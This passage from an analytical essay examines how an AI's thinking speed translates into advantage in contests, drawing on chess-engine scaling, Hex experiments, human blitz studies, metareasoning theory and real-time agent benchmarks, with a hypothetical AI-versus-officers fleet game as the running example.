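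A test of search depth shows the same decline. When Stockfish played itself with one side searching one ply deeper, that side gained 191 points at depth 8, 89 at depth 12 and 52 at depth 18. Stockfish 18's branching factor at depth 18 is about 2, so by the depth formula a thousandfold speed-up from there would add ten plies. At 52 points each, they would add 520 points, enough for a 95% score. The real gain is probably smaller, since each ply seems to add less than the one before.

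Parallel thinking also works well in chess. At the 60-second setting, Stockfish gained 179 points from using eight processor threads instead of one. Giving one thread eight times as long gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling. At that rate, the eight threads were equivalent to one processor running about five and a half times as fast. Threads can divide the branches of the tree among themselves, much as the copies in the fleet game divided up the enemy's replies.

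Better software can substitute for a good deal of speed. Stockfish 17 came out in September 2024, about three years after Stockfish 14 (Computer Chess Index, 2026). In ten-second games, the older version needed around six times as long to play as well as the newer one. In sixty-second games, the testers put the ratio at 16, but they extrapolated that figure, because Stockfish 14 still lost with eight times as long, the most they tried. A rival could therefore cancel an AI's sixfold speed advantage with a few years of ordinary programming.

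### Why the gains shrink near perfect play

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If that is right, two players who think for long enough will draw nearly every game, and more time can't help either of them win. Tomašev and colleagues saw signs of this when AlphaZero played itself at one second per move and then at one minute. Longer thinking produced more draws in ordinary chess and in all nine rule variants they tried. In ordinary chess, White's advantage from moving first also shrank, as its average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%.

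People disagree about how much the strongest chess engines still gain from extra speed. In a computer-chess forum thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) estimated that doubling the speed used to add about 70 Elo points but now adds almost none for top engines. Another member objected that, if this were true at every speed, one could keep halving the thinking time without making the engine weaker. The gain can vanish only where the engine already has enough time to play almost perfectly.

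The Stockfish tests suggest the estimate is too low for short games. Stockfish 17.1 gained 29 points from 20% more time, which would be about 110 points per doubling if the rate held. Versions going back to Stockfish 5 gained similar amounts. But only about half of those games were draws, so a better move had a fair chance of changing the result.

The starting position strongly affects the measured gap between two engines. The testers had Stockfish 17 play Stockfish 14 at 60 seconds, with each engine taking both sides of every opening. Stockfish 17 finished 164 points ahead from openings that gave one side a clear advantage, but only 72 points ahead from more balanced ones, because 62% of the paired games from balanced openings ended level, compared with 15% from the unbalanced openings. The newer engine was equally strong in both tests, but in the balanced games its opponent could make a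 few small errors and still draw.

A flat rating curve can mean that more thinking produces no better moves, or that it produces better moves that don't change the result. In war, if the enemy can hold its position with competent play, an AI with 83 hours of thought per order may give better orders and still not win. Its advantage comes from the enemy's mistakes and is limited by how many the enemy makes.

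Human chess players make many mistakes. Stockfish's rating in 2021 was 3547, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Taken at face value, the 665-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 98%. More speed would add very little to that score, but only because it is already close to 100%.

Other games leave more room for improvement at the highest level than chess does. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess compared with shogi and Go. AlphaZero won 90 of its 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, losing eight and drawing two. Shogi also has far more possible positions, about 10<sup>71</sup> compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for chess, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

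Blass also describes an artificial game in which extra time doesn't help, for a different reason. Two engines play 20 moves, and the winner then depends on whether the number of possible continuations 50 plies long is odd or even. If that count takes 24 hours to calculate, an engine with two hours does no better than one with one hour, although both are far from perfect play. An engine fast enough to finish the count in time would win almost every game. In a real problem with this structure, the first few doublings of speed would not help a fast thinker, but the next would give it a decisive advantage.

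### Trading training for thinking time

A game-playing program can use computation in training or during the game, where it is called test-time compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other, using Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has no draws and can be played on a board of any size. An existing program plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each player fell short of perfect play.

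Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and played the snapshots against one another. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. In Jones's summary, a player with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones says this similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a useful way to picture search as a series of tries at finding a good plan.

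Jones then varied how many positions a trained model could examine before each move, from 1 to 512. Larger searches made the same model stronger, along an S-shaped curve. On the 9 × 9 board, a model with ten times more training needed about 15 times less test-time compute to reach the same strength, down to the minimum search of one position. At that rate, a hundred times more thinking per move improves play about as much as fifty times more training. If the same held for the fleet game, the officers' side could cancel the AI's entire speed advantage by using a planner of the same kind with fifty times the training.

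The exchange rate between training and thinking applies only to play that is better than random and short of perfect. Once play is perfect, neither more training nor more thinking improves it. The advantage of extra compute also shrinks quickly as problems get harder. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a hundredfold increase extends perfect play by little more than two board sizes.

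Jones found no sudden jumps in strength as compute increased, but wondered whether this was peculiar to Hex. Later work suggests that more compute can weaken play in some other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) gave AlphaZero-style players a fixed 300 search steps per move and varied the size of their networks. Bigger networks generally played better in Connect Four and in Pentago, a larger relative of noughts and crosses. In checkers and Oware, an African board game, play improved up to a certain network size and then got worse. The largest networks became more accurate about late positions, which come up often in those games but matter less, and less accurate about the early positions where the important decisions are made. The experiment didn't vary thinking time, so it doesn't show that longer search hurts. But a longer search relies on the network's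 judgement at every step, and in these two games more computation had made that judgement worse.

### People with more and less time

Chess engines are a doubtful guide to Bostrom's speed superintelligence because they don't think like people. How people play with more or less time is closer evidence.

Strong chess players lose little of their playing strength when they have to hurry. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving*, Gobet and Simon (1996) looked at Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once. Someone playing six games simultaneously has about a sixth of the usual time for each, while the opponents can think throughout. Kasparov performed only slightly below his tournament level. Gobet and Simon concluded that top players depend far more on recognising familiar patterns than on looking ahead.

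Burns reached a similar conclusion in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), using results from blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Players had less than 5% of the normal time, yet their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ordinary ratings. This shows that the best slow players are usually the best fast ones, but not that they play as well in blitz, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone got worse by a similar amount.

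Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to check for blunders in hundreds of rapid and slow games by the same 23 grandmasters. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in the rapid games, and bigger ones. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that looking ahead matters more than the pattern-recognition account implies.

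These results are consistent if players recognize a good candidate move within seconds and use further thought mostly to catch errors in it. A sped-up grandmaster would then gain a good deal from the first few doublings of thinking time, by blundering less, and perhaps not much from later ones. However, none of the three studies tested more than normal tournament time, so they don't show how a grandmaster would play with a hundred times as much.

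### What a board game provides

Searching the small tree worked because chess meets four conditions. Its rules are exact, so the program could list every move and compute the result of each. Both players can see the whole position, whereas a poker player must guess the opponent's cards and a weather forecaster starts from incomplete measurements. Each game has a clear result, so a program can learn from millions of finished games which positions tend to win. Finally, the board doesn't change until a player moves.

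The first condition may be the easiest to relax. Tomašev and colleagues mention a later version of AlphaZero that stayed as strong at chess without an exact simulator of the game, because it learned its own model of how positions change. But it could practise on as many games as it needed, all under the same rules, whereas a naval staff has only a handful of past campaigns to learn from, most of them fought with different ships.

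The last condition lets a player think for a long time with little disadvantage. A chess player uses up time on the clock, and many engines go on thinking during the opponent's turn, but no piece moves in the meantime. The hourly schedule has much the same effect for the two fleets. Without it, the enemy's ships would keep moving while the AI worked out where to meet them.

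## What thinking costs when the world does not wait

If enemy ships keep moving while an AI plans, another minute of thought may improve its order but also delays it by a minute. The AI should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement exceeds the expected loss from delay. A faster AI improves its order more in each minute, so under the same rule it should stop at a different point.

### When to stop thinking

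AI researchers worked out versions of this rule in the 1980s, mainly for robots and game programs. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone past.

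Because the time available keeps changing, a program that produces nothing until it finishes is a poor choice. Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which return an answer whenever they are interrupted and a better one the longer they have run. A chess search can work this way by keeping the best move found so far. Dean and Boddy also worked out when to stop planning in a simple case where only the total time spent planning and acting matters. For example, a robot choosing a route should keep planning as long as each extra second of planning shortens the trip by more than a second.

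Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalised this by treating each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from the delay. In the procedure Schut and Wooldridge (2002) summarise in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, the agent keeps doing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then acts. Suppose the AI's best order so far is worth 60 points, and another minute of thought has a one-in-five chance of finding an order worth 80. The expected benefit is 4 points. If a minute's delay loses 3 points, the AI should keep thinking, and if it loses 5, it should send the order it has.

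A program can use the same calculation to choose what to think about. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, describes a refined version that won six of eight games against a six-ply search while examining about 60 times fewer positions. Eight games is a small sample, and the count of positions excludes the computation used to choose them. Still, the result suggests that a slower AI can make up for much of its disadvantage in speed by choosing more carefully what to think about.

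*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that a thinker who checks only whether the next minute of thought is worth the delay tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one step. If a better order takes two minutes to find, the first minute looks worthless on its own. The paper also proves that, on average, the best policy loses no more by thinking than a perfect answer would add. If perfect knowledge would improve the order by 20 points and each minute of delay loses 2 points, the best policy thinks for at most ten minutes on average. That limit is the same for fast and slow thinkers, but an AI with *s* = 100 can fit a hundred times as much thinking into it.

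The thinker may not know how much harm a delay will do. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer advising her doctors must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she doesn't need one, using one could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure, treatment becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, until it is no better than none. More computation would give a better estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but waiting does harm only if she has it. The computer therefore has to use its current, uncertain estimate to decide how long to spend improving that estimate.

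Delay can also do harm when a decision stays in force until the next one replaces it, like a standing order to a fleet. Until a new order arrives, the ships may be following a plan based on conditions that have since changed. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) points out that a system that is always right but answers *L* seconds late leaves an outdated answer in place for about *L* seconds every time the right answer changes. If the right order changes once a minute and the AI takes six seconds to respond, its order is right 90% of the time. If the right order changes every ten seconds, the same AI's order is right 40% of the time, and an AI ten times faster would be right 94% of the time.

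A fast thinker can also base its decision on fresher information. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that takes its sensor readings once, before it starts to think, and has to predict from them what conditions will be when it acts. A robot that needs ten seconds of thought must take its readings at least ten seconds before it acts, while one that thinks a hundred times faster can take them a tenth of a second before. The faster robot's forecast is more likely to be right, partly because it doesn't look as far ahead.

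### A model of thinking against delay

A simple model shows how speed changes the best stopping time. It is an invented illustration, not a result from any of these papers, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose that a decision made after *t* minutes of wall-clock time has the value

(1 − e<sup>−*st*/*τ*</sup>) · e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

The first factor is the quality of the decision, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the thinker works. The constant *τ* is the subjective time that thinking needs to pay off: after *τ* minutes of subjective time, the decision has reached 63% of its possible quality. The second factor is the share of the opportunity that remains, and *λ* is the rate at which the opportunity decays. The value is highest when the proportional gain from another moment of thought exactly equals the proportional loss from delay. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping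 time:

*t*\* = (*τ*/*s*) · ln(1 + *s*/(*λτ*))

The table uses *τ* = 10 minutes and *λ* = 0.1 per minute, so half of the opportunity is gone after about seven minutes.

| Speed ratio | Acts after | Subjective thinking | Value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.46 minutes (28 seconds) | 46 minutes | 0.95 |
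| 1,000 | 0.07 minutes (4 seconds) | 69 minutes | 0.99 |

The faster thinker acts sooner and still thinks for longer in subjective time. But at high speeds, its subjective thinking time grows only with the logarithm of its speed, so each further tenfold increase adds about 23 minutes. In the hourly fleet game, an AI with *s* = 100 could use its whole budget of 5,000 minutes without penalty, but in this model it does best to stop after 46 subjective minutes, because by then the plan is nearly as good as it will get and the opportunity is shrinking.

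The AI gets most of its advantage by using its speed both to think more than the human and to act sooner. If it did only as much thinking as the human, it would act after four seconds, and its decision would be worth about 0.50. If it spent as long thinking as the human, its decision would also be worth about 0.50. Both are twice the human's 0.25, but well below the 0.95 it gets by doing some of each.

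The best achievable value depends only on the ratio *s*/(*λτ*), so making the world a hundred times slower raises it as much as making the thinker a hundred times faster. A human can also reach 0.95 in a contest where the opportunity takes nearly twelve hours to halve. An AI with *s* = 100 reaches only 0.25 if the opportunity halves every four seconds.

The model favours fast thinkers by assuming that more thought never makes a decision worse, which isn't true of current language models, and by leaving out delays outside the thinker, which speed can't shorten. Opportunities may also disappear all at once. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested small, fast decision-making programs on a simulated conveyor where a default action replaced any late decision, however good. If nothing is lost before such a deadline, a thinker should use all the time it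 has, as both fleets do under the hourly schedule.

### Slowing the world down

Making a game 64 times slower is easier than making a leading AI model 64 times faster. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) slowed the clock in 100 small visual games without changing the tasks or the model. In one game, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving.

At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed. It passed 17% when the games ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower, and 75% when each game paused until the model acted. The largest gain, 31 points, came between the four-times and 16-times slowdowns. The invented model also gains most at middling speeds, where the thinker is just becoming fast enough for the task.

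The experiment also shows that longer reasoning helps mainly when the model has time to use it. At normal speed, GPT-6 Astra passed 8% of the games with low reasoning effort and 9% with the highest. It passed 42% and 57% when the games ran 64 times slower, and 58% and 75% when they were paused. At normal speed, the delay from the extra reasoning cancelled nearly all of its benefit.

The gap between 57% and 75% is harder to explain. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks remain difficult as long as the game is changing at all. If so, even a model 64 times faster than GPT-6 Astra would fail many games it can solve when they stand still.

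### Realtime-Bench and its three clocks

A model's answer can be slow because the model thought for too long or because the provider's computers were slow to deliver its output. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running the same tasks on different clocks. It has 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game it has to steer a moving snake to five apples. The agent receives one screenshot per second and a list of what it can click on, and replies with a single action, which may be to wait.

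On the wall clock, the world advances for as long as the model takes to answer. The paused clock stops the world while the model thinks. On the token clock, the world advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so a model that writes 640 tokens before acting loses ten seconds on any hardware.

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models on the wall clock, three times each. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 42% to 44% of the tasks in each run at high effort, but only 36% of the tasks were completed in all three runs. They then compared six other models on all three clocks, at low and high reasoning effort. The table gives the results for one of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with wall-clock figures from its first run.

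| Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Token | 44% | 30% |
| Wall | 18% | 14% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 35 of the 50 tasks when the world waited, but only seven in real time, and six in each of the next two runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 70% when the world waited and fell to 24% in real time. Both models could solve most of the tasks but usually couldn't do so in time. Slow hardware was only part of the problem, since the two models still scored just 30% and 34% on the token clock, where hardware speed makes no difference.

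On the paused clock, higher effort helped all six models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 42% to 58%. Tang and colleagues describe the effect under time pressure as mixed. On the token clock, higher effort cut Claude Opus 5's score by 14 points but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Their wall-clock examples also include both gains and losses, but these come from the first run only. Averaged over all three runs, all six models scored lower at high effort, by 2.7 to 7.3 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that the extra reasoning usually hurt scores more than it helped.

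Tang and colleagues also varied the rate of the token clock, which comes close to measuring how much faster thinking helps. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64 and 56% at 128, compared with 62% when the world was paused. Two doublings of speed therefore closed most of the gap. Kimi K3 gained only two points from the first doubling and 34 from the second, while Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. At Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second, the time spent writing tokens would probably lower most of these models' scores very little on tasks like these. But the token clock leaves out the time needed to send and process each screenshot, so a real system would gain less.

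The researchers had GPT-6 Astra review the records of the agents' failures on the wall clock and assign one main cause to each. Since a model chose the labels, the shares are approximate. Of 2,326 labelled failures, 19% came from thinking for too long. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move. It wrote 1,501 tokens, which would take about two seconds at 750 tokens per second.

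Another 13% of failures came from acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% came from losing track of a change. In one web task, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises. A later update reopened one, but the model moved on even though the new screen showed the change. Unfinished attempts, some caused by slow service, made up 20.6% of the failures, and errors in operating the interface made up 15.8%. More speed would help with only some of these failures. Three fast models with a fixed reasoning effort almost never failed by thinking too long, yet 26% of their failures came from misjudging whether to act.

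### Where people are still faster

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online and collected five human attempts at each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Over all 50 tasks, the success rate was about 33% for people and 43% for GPT-6 Astra.

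The researchers attribute the web result to people needing time to understand unfamiliar rules, whereas the models already know a lot about such sites and take in detailed instructions quickly. That is plausible, but slow reading can't be the whole explanation, because the participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. The participants also had no practice, and a professional ticket buyer might do much better.

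In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. If a person's action is roughly comparable to an agent's, the agents' speed ratio was between 0.08 and 0.3. GPT-5.6 Sol writes many times faster than a person talks, but it took 4.5 to 5.7 seconds per decision in this test because each time it had to process a screenshot and write an action, usually after writing some reasoning.

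Aggarwal and Welleck's smaller comparison had a similar result. One of the researchers played 20 of their 100 games, each for the first time, and won nine (45%), averaging 2.2 minutes per game. GPT-6 Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt and won 9% of the full set. One player's results in 20 games can't establish how good people are in general, but the difference in time is large.

Today's models are often slower than people in quick games. Similarly, an AI with a speed ratio of 100 at naval planning might have a ratio below 1 at steering a ship away from a torpedo, where a human helmsman reacts in under a second.

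Making a model answer faster isn't enough if its answers get much worse. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on six types of game. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a decision model that picks from a list of possible actions, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. In real time, it averaged 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Jev averaged 13.51. The highest real-time average for any model was only 16.62, from one that took 0.82 seconds per response. The quickest model tested, at 0.25 seconds, averaged 7.42.

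Even a response in under a second can be too slow. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the position, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved one square, and turning left killed it.

An agent can avoid some of the harm from delay by doing its slow thinking before the task starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games, and write short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average on new tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without help from the slower model during play. This worked because the new tasks had the same rules as the practice games, so GPT-6.1-sol could prepare advice for situations that were likely to come up again. In the fleet game, the AI could prepare the same way for enemy moves it expects,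 but an unexpected move would force it to think again while the ships were moving.

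## Replanning between an opponent's moves

An AI can also prepare between moves during a contest. While the officers in the fleet game are settling their orders, the AI can't know what they will do, but it can work out answers to the replies it expects, write standing orders for situations that may come up, or revise its plan as reports come in.

### Thinking on the opponent's time

Chess programmers call thinking during the opponent's turn "pondering". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pondering* page describes how a program can guess the opponent's move, play it on its internal board and start searching for a reply. If the guess is right (a "ponder hit"), the program has a head start and can move at once or search further. If it is wrong, the program takes the move back and begins again. The program can instead consider all the opponent's moves, which prepares it for more of them but leaves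 less time for each.

Suppose the fleets took turns and the officers spent an hour on each move. With *s* = 100, the AI would have 100 subjective hours while it waited. If it could identify 20 plausible replies, it could spend five subjective hours on each and send a well-considered answer as soon as it saw which one the officers had chosen. In the thinking-budget formula, *w* includes time spent waiting for a reply. Pondering recovers some of that time if the AI prepared for the actual reply.

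Splitting the time equally among possible replies works poorly if some are much more likely than others. Suppose the value of an answer grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it, as playing strength very roughly does in chess. The expected gain from an extra minute on a reply is then proportional to the reply's probability divided by the time already spent on it, so the best split gives each reply a share of the time equal to its probability. Out of 100 hours, a reply with a 50% chance would get 50 hours and one with a 1% chance would get one.

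In *Higher than expected by me efficiency of Ponder ON*, Laskos measured the benefit of pondering by having the engine Komodo play itself. Over 4,000 very fast games, the side that pondered gained 115 Elo points. Over another 4,000, a side with twice the time gained 149. Pondering therefore gave 77% of the gain from doubling the time, or about as much as running 1.71 times faster. Komodo guessed the opponent's move correctly about 65% of the time, and even wrong guesses helped a little because some of the positions it searched came up later through different moves. Other forum members objected that an engine can guess its own moves too easily. Laskos then had Komodo play Stockfish, where 55% of guesses were right and pondering still gave 71% of the gain from doubling the time.

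A programmer in the forum thread *How much elo is pondering worth?* gives a much lower figure, a time saving of about 30% and a gain of perhaps 20 Elo points. When two programs both ponder and both guess well, each replies almost instantly and leaves the other no time to ponder. Human officers who take an hour over every order would leave a program far more time.

The share of correct guesses can also be misleading. A contributor to *Pondering?* points out that a program might guess 60% of moves correctly and still waste 90% of its pondering time. This would happen if the opponent played 30 predictable moves in 10 seconds each and 20 surprising ones in 135 seconds each. The pattern is plausible because, the contributor argues, players often think for a long time when they are about to decide against the obvious move. The AI would then have the most time to prepare when it was most likely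 to be preparing for the wrong move.

More copies help here, unlike with a single long line of reasoning, because 20 copies could give each of the 20 replies the full 100 hours. Himstedt (2005) proposed a similar method for chess, in which several processors search positions further along the expected line of play, even before the opponent's turn begins. In *Optimistically Parallelizing Parallel Search Processes*, Hartmann (2013) reviews the thesis that followed and reports that Himstedt's programs finished third at the 2007 and 2008 computer chess world championships. Hartmann adds that the method should work even better in games with more predictable play.

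Language models can also think during an opponent's turn. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-5 played chess with high reasoning effort. While one player thought, a faster, low-effort version guessed three likely moves, and the waiting player started working out a reply to each. At least one guess was right 54.7% of the time, but the games finished only 19.5% sooner, partly because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought anyway. In a simulated online shop, models guessed which look-ups a customer's request would need. This took them two or three seconds, compared with about 30 for a person to type a message, and they correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the look-ups.

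An agent's guesses can be better when it is waiting for a computer instead of a person. In *ObsSpec* (2026), a small model predicted the output of 47,762 commands and got 66.4% of them exactly right. Predictions took 0.10 seconds on average, while the commands took 1.69 seconds. The output of a command that creates a folder is easy to predict because there normally isn't any, but the output of a command that returns the current date is nearly impossible to predict. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that drafts several possible outputs, starts work on each, and keeps only the work whose draft matches the real output exactly.

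All these systems must be able to discard their preparations. Ye and colleagues note that a chess program can take back a guessed move, but an agent may not be able to undo deleting records or placing an order. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore lets an agent carry out predicted actions early only if those actions read information without changing anything. Similarly, the fleet AI could draft orders for 20 possible enemy replies, but it couldn't carry them all out with the same ships.

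An agent can also study the situation in general without guessing a particular reply. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into background and question, and let models think about the background first. The models then needed about a fifth as much test-time compute to reach the same accuracy. The preparation helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. When models had a large compute budget after the question arrived, the prepared models did slightly worse than unprepared ones on one of the two problem sets, perhaps because their notes contained irrelevant material.

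### When the opponent prepares as well

The officers can think while the AI is thinking, so a delay may help them more than it helps the AI. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, models a game in which both players prepare during a turn, but only the player whose turn it is uses clock time. In one example, an attack and the defence against it each take four units of analysis. The attacker completes two units per period, so its attack is ready after two periods. The defender completes one unit in each period that the attacker spends thinking and one more on its own turn. The attack therefore succeeds only if it comes after exactly two periods, because a third would give the defender time to finish its defence.

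If the attacker were twice as fast, the attack would be ready after one period and would work after one or two periods. If the defender could prepare four times as fast during the attacker's turn, it would have a defence after one period, and the attack would never work.

Seven also works out when a player can check every reply the opponent might find. If both sides are equally fast and start unprepared, the player can do this only by examining every reply that exists, because the opponent always has its own turn as extra time. A speed advantage removes this handicap. With *s* = 100 and an hour for the officers' turn, the AI could check everything they might find after about 36 seconds of its own turn. However, the calculation assumes both sides examine possible replies in the same order, so the officers never think of something missing from the AI's list.

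### Contingency plans

A contingency plan says what to do in each of several situations, so nobody has to think when one arises. Such plans suit tasks where the AI is slow to react. An AI might take five seconds to decide how a ship should avoid a torpedo, but it could write the rule an hour earlier and leave the ship's steering system to apply it in a fraction of a second.

The number of cases grows quickly as the plan covers more exchanges. If the enemy has 20 plausible replies in each exchange, the AI needs 20 answers to plan one exchange, 400 to plan two and 8,000 to plan three. Its 100 subjective hours would give it five hours per case for one exchange, 15 minutes for two and 45 seconds for three. To plan each further exchange with the same care, it would have to think 20 times faster.

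A planner can avoid much of this by grouping situations. If the 20 replies called for only three different answers, three exchanges would produce 27 cases, leaving 3 hours and 42 minutes for each. But to group well, the planner has to know which differences matter, and an enemy can look for a move that the groups handle badly. Thinking faster helps the planner write the answers, but it may not help much with noticing that an important case is missing.

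### Correcting instead of forecasting

Engineers use receding-horizon control when a situation is too uncertain to plan from start to finish. The controller plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. The later steps still affect which first step it chooses.

Suppose an unknown current pushes the fleet sideways at 2 kilometres an hour, and a new plan takes five hours of human thought. The officers can correct their course every five hours, and the ships drift 10 kilometres in that time. An AI with *s* = 100 finishes the same planning in three minutes, during which the ships drift 100 metres. If position reports arrived ten minutes late, the AI's information would be 13 minutes old when it finished planning, and the error would be about 430 metres.

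Neither side predicted the current. The officers needed a forecast that would hold for more than five hours, while the AI needed one that would hold for only 13 minutes. Speed reduced the foresight the AI needed, and that may be easier than improving its foresight. The same approach can work even in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow rapidly, if corrections arrive before the errors become large.

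Frequent replanning works only while a later move can repair an earlier one. Suppose a channel takes six hours to pass, is too narrow to turn in, and has a minefield at the far end. A planner that looks only three hours ahead doesn't detect the mines and sends its fleet in. Even if it then replans every three minutes, it can't turn the fleet around. Before an irreversible move, the planner has to forecast as far ahead as the move's consequences reach. If it can't, it should keep its options open, for example by sending one ship first.

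*PilotRL* (2025) gives some evidence on how often a language-model agent should replan. On BabyAI, a set of small navigation and object-moving tasks, the trained agent's success rate was 14.96% lower when it replanned every five steps than when it replanned after every step. It averaged 24.5 steps per task when it replanned every five steps, 18.2 when it replanned every two, and fewer still when it replanned after every step. But nothing happens in BabyAI while the agent is thinking, so it loses no opportunities by replanning.

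### Tileworld

Replanning takes time in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear while it plans and moves. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to test how firmly an agent should stick to a plan. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and whether the agent replanned after every step or only at the end of a plan.

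When planning was slow, agents that replanned after every step did worse than those that finished their plans. As planning became faster, the frequent replanners caught up with the others in fast-changing worlds, where plans soon became outdated. The best agents replanned only when something relevant happened, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

A higher speed ratio shortens planning relative to the opponent's moves. If planning takes as long as four moves at human speed, it takes a twenty-fifth of a move at *s* = 100. A fast AI should therefore be more willing to reconsider its plan, though it still gains by ignoring changes that don't affect the plan.

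In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld with several kinds of goal. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Agents that stuck to their plans generally scored higher, and their advantage was largest at moderate rates of change. In slow worlds, agents usually had enough time to think anyway. In the fastest worlds, every agent failed at nearly everything, and passing up a good new opportunity also did more harm.

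Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which the most committed agent did worse than the least committed one. But Pollack's method let an agent interrupt its plan for new options that looked important enough, so even the most committed agent was probably doing some of the selective replanning that worked best in the earlier experiments.

### A planner and a reactor together

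Kinny and Georgeff's agents had to stop moving while they planned. A system with two processors can move and plan at the same time. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in three games, collectively called Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road with moving cars. In Snake, it collects food that soon disappears, and dies if it hits an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner.

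Each game advanced one step whenever the agent had generated a fixed number of tokens, as with the token clock in Realtime-Bench. If the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, the game used a default action. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose one action per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and wrote a sequence of actions. In a third design, the planning model wrote a short program that chose each action based on the current state of the game, in effect a contingency plan.

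AgileThinker, Wen and colleagues' proposed system, runs the planner and the reactor at the same time. The planner keeps reasoning about how the game should proceed. Near the end of each step, the reactor reads the latest state and the planner's output so far, even if it is unfinished, and picks an action. The table shows scores averaged over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is roughly the best result seen.

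| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Contingency program | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

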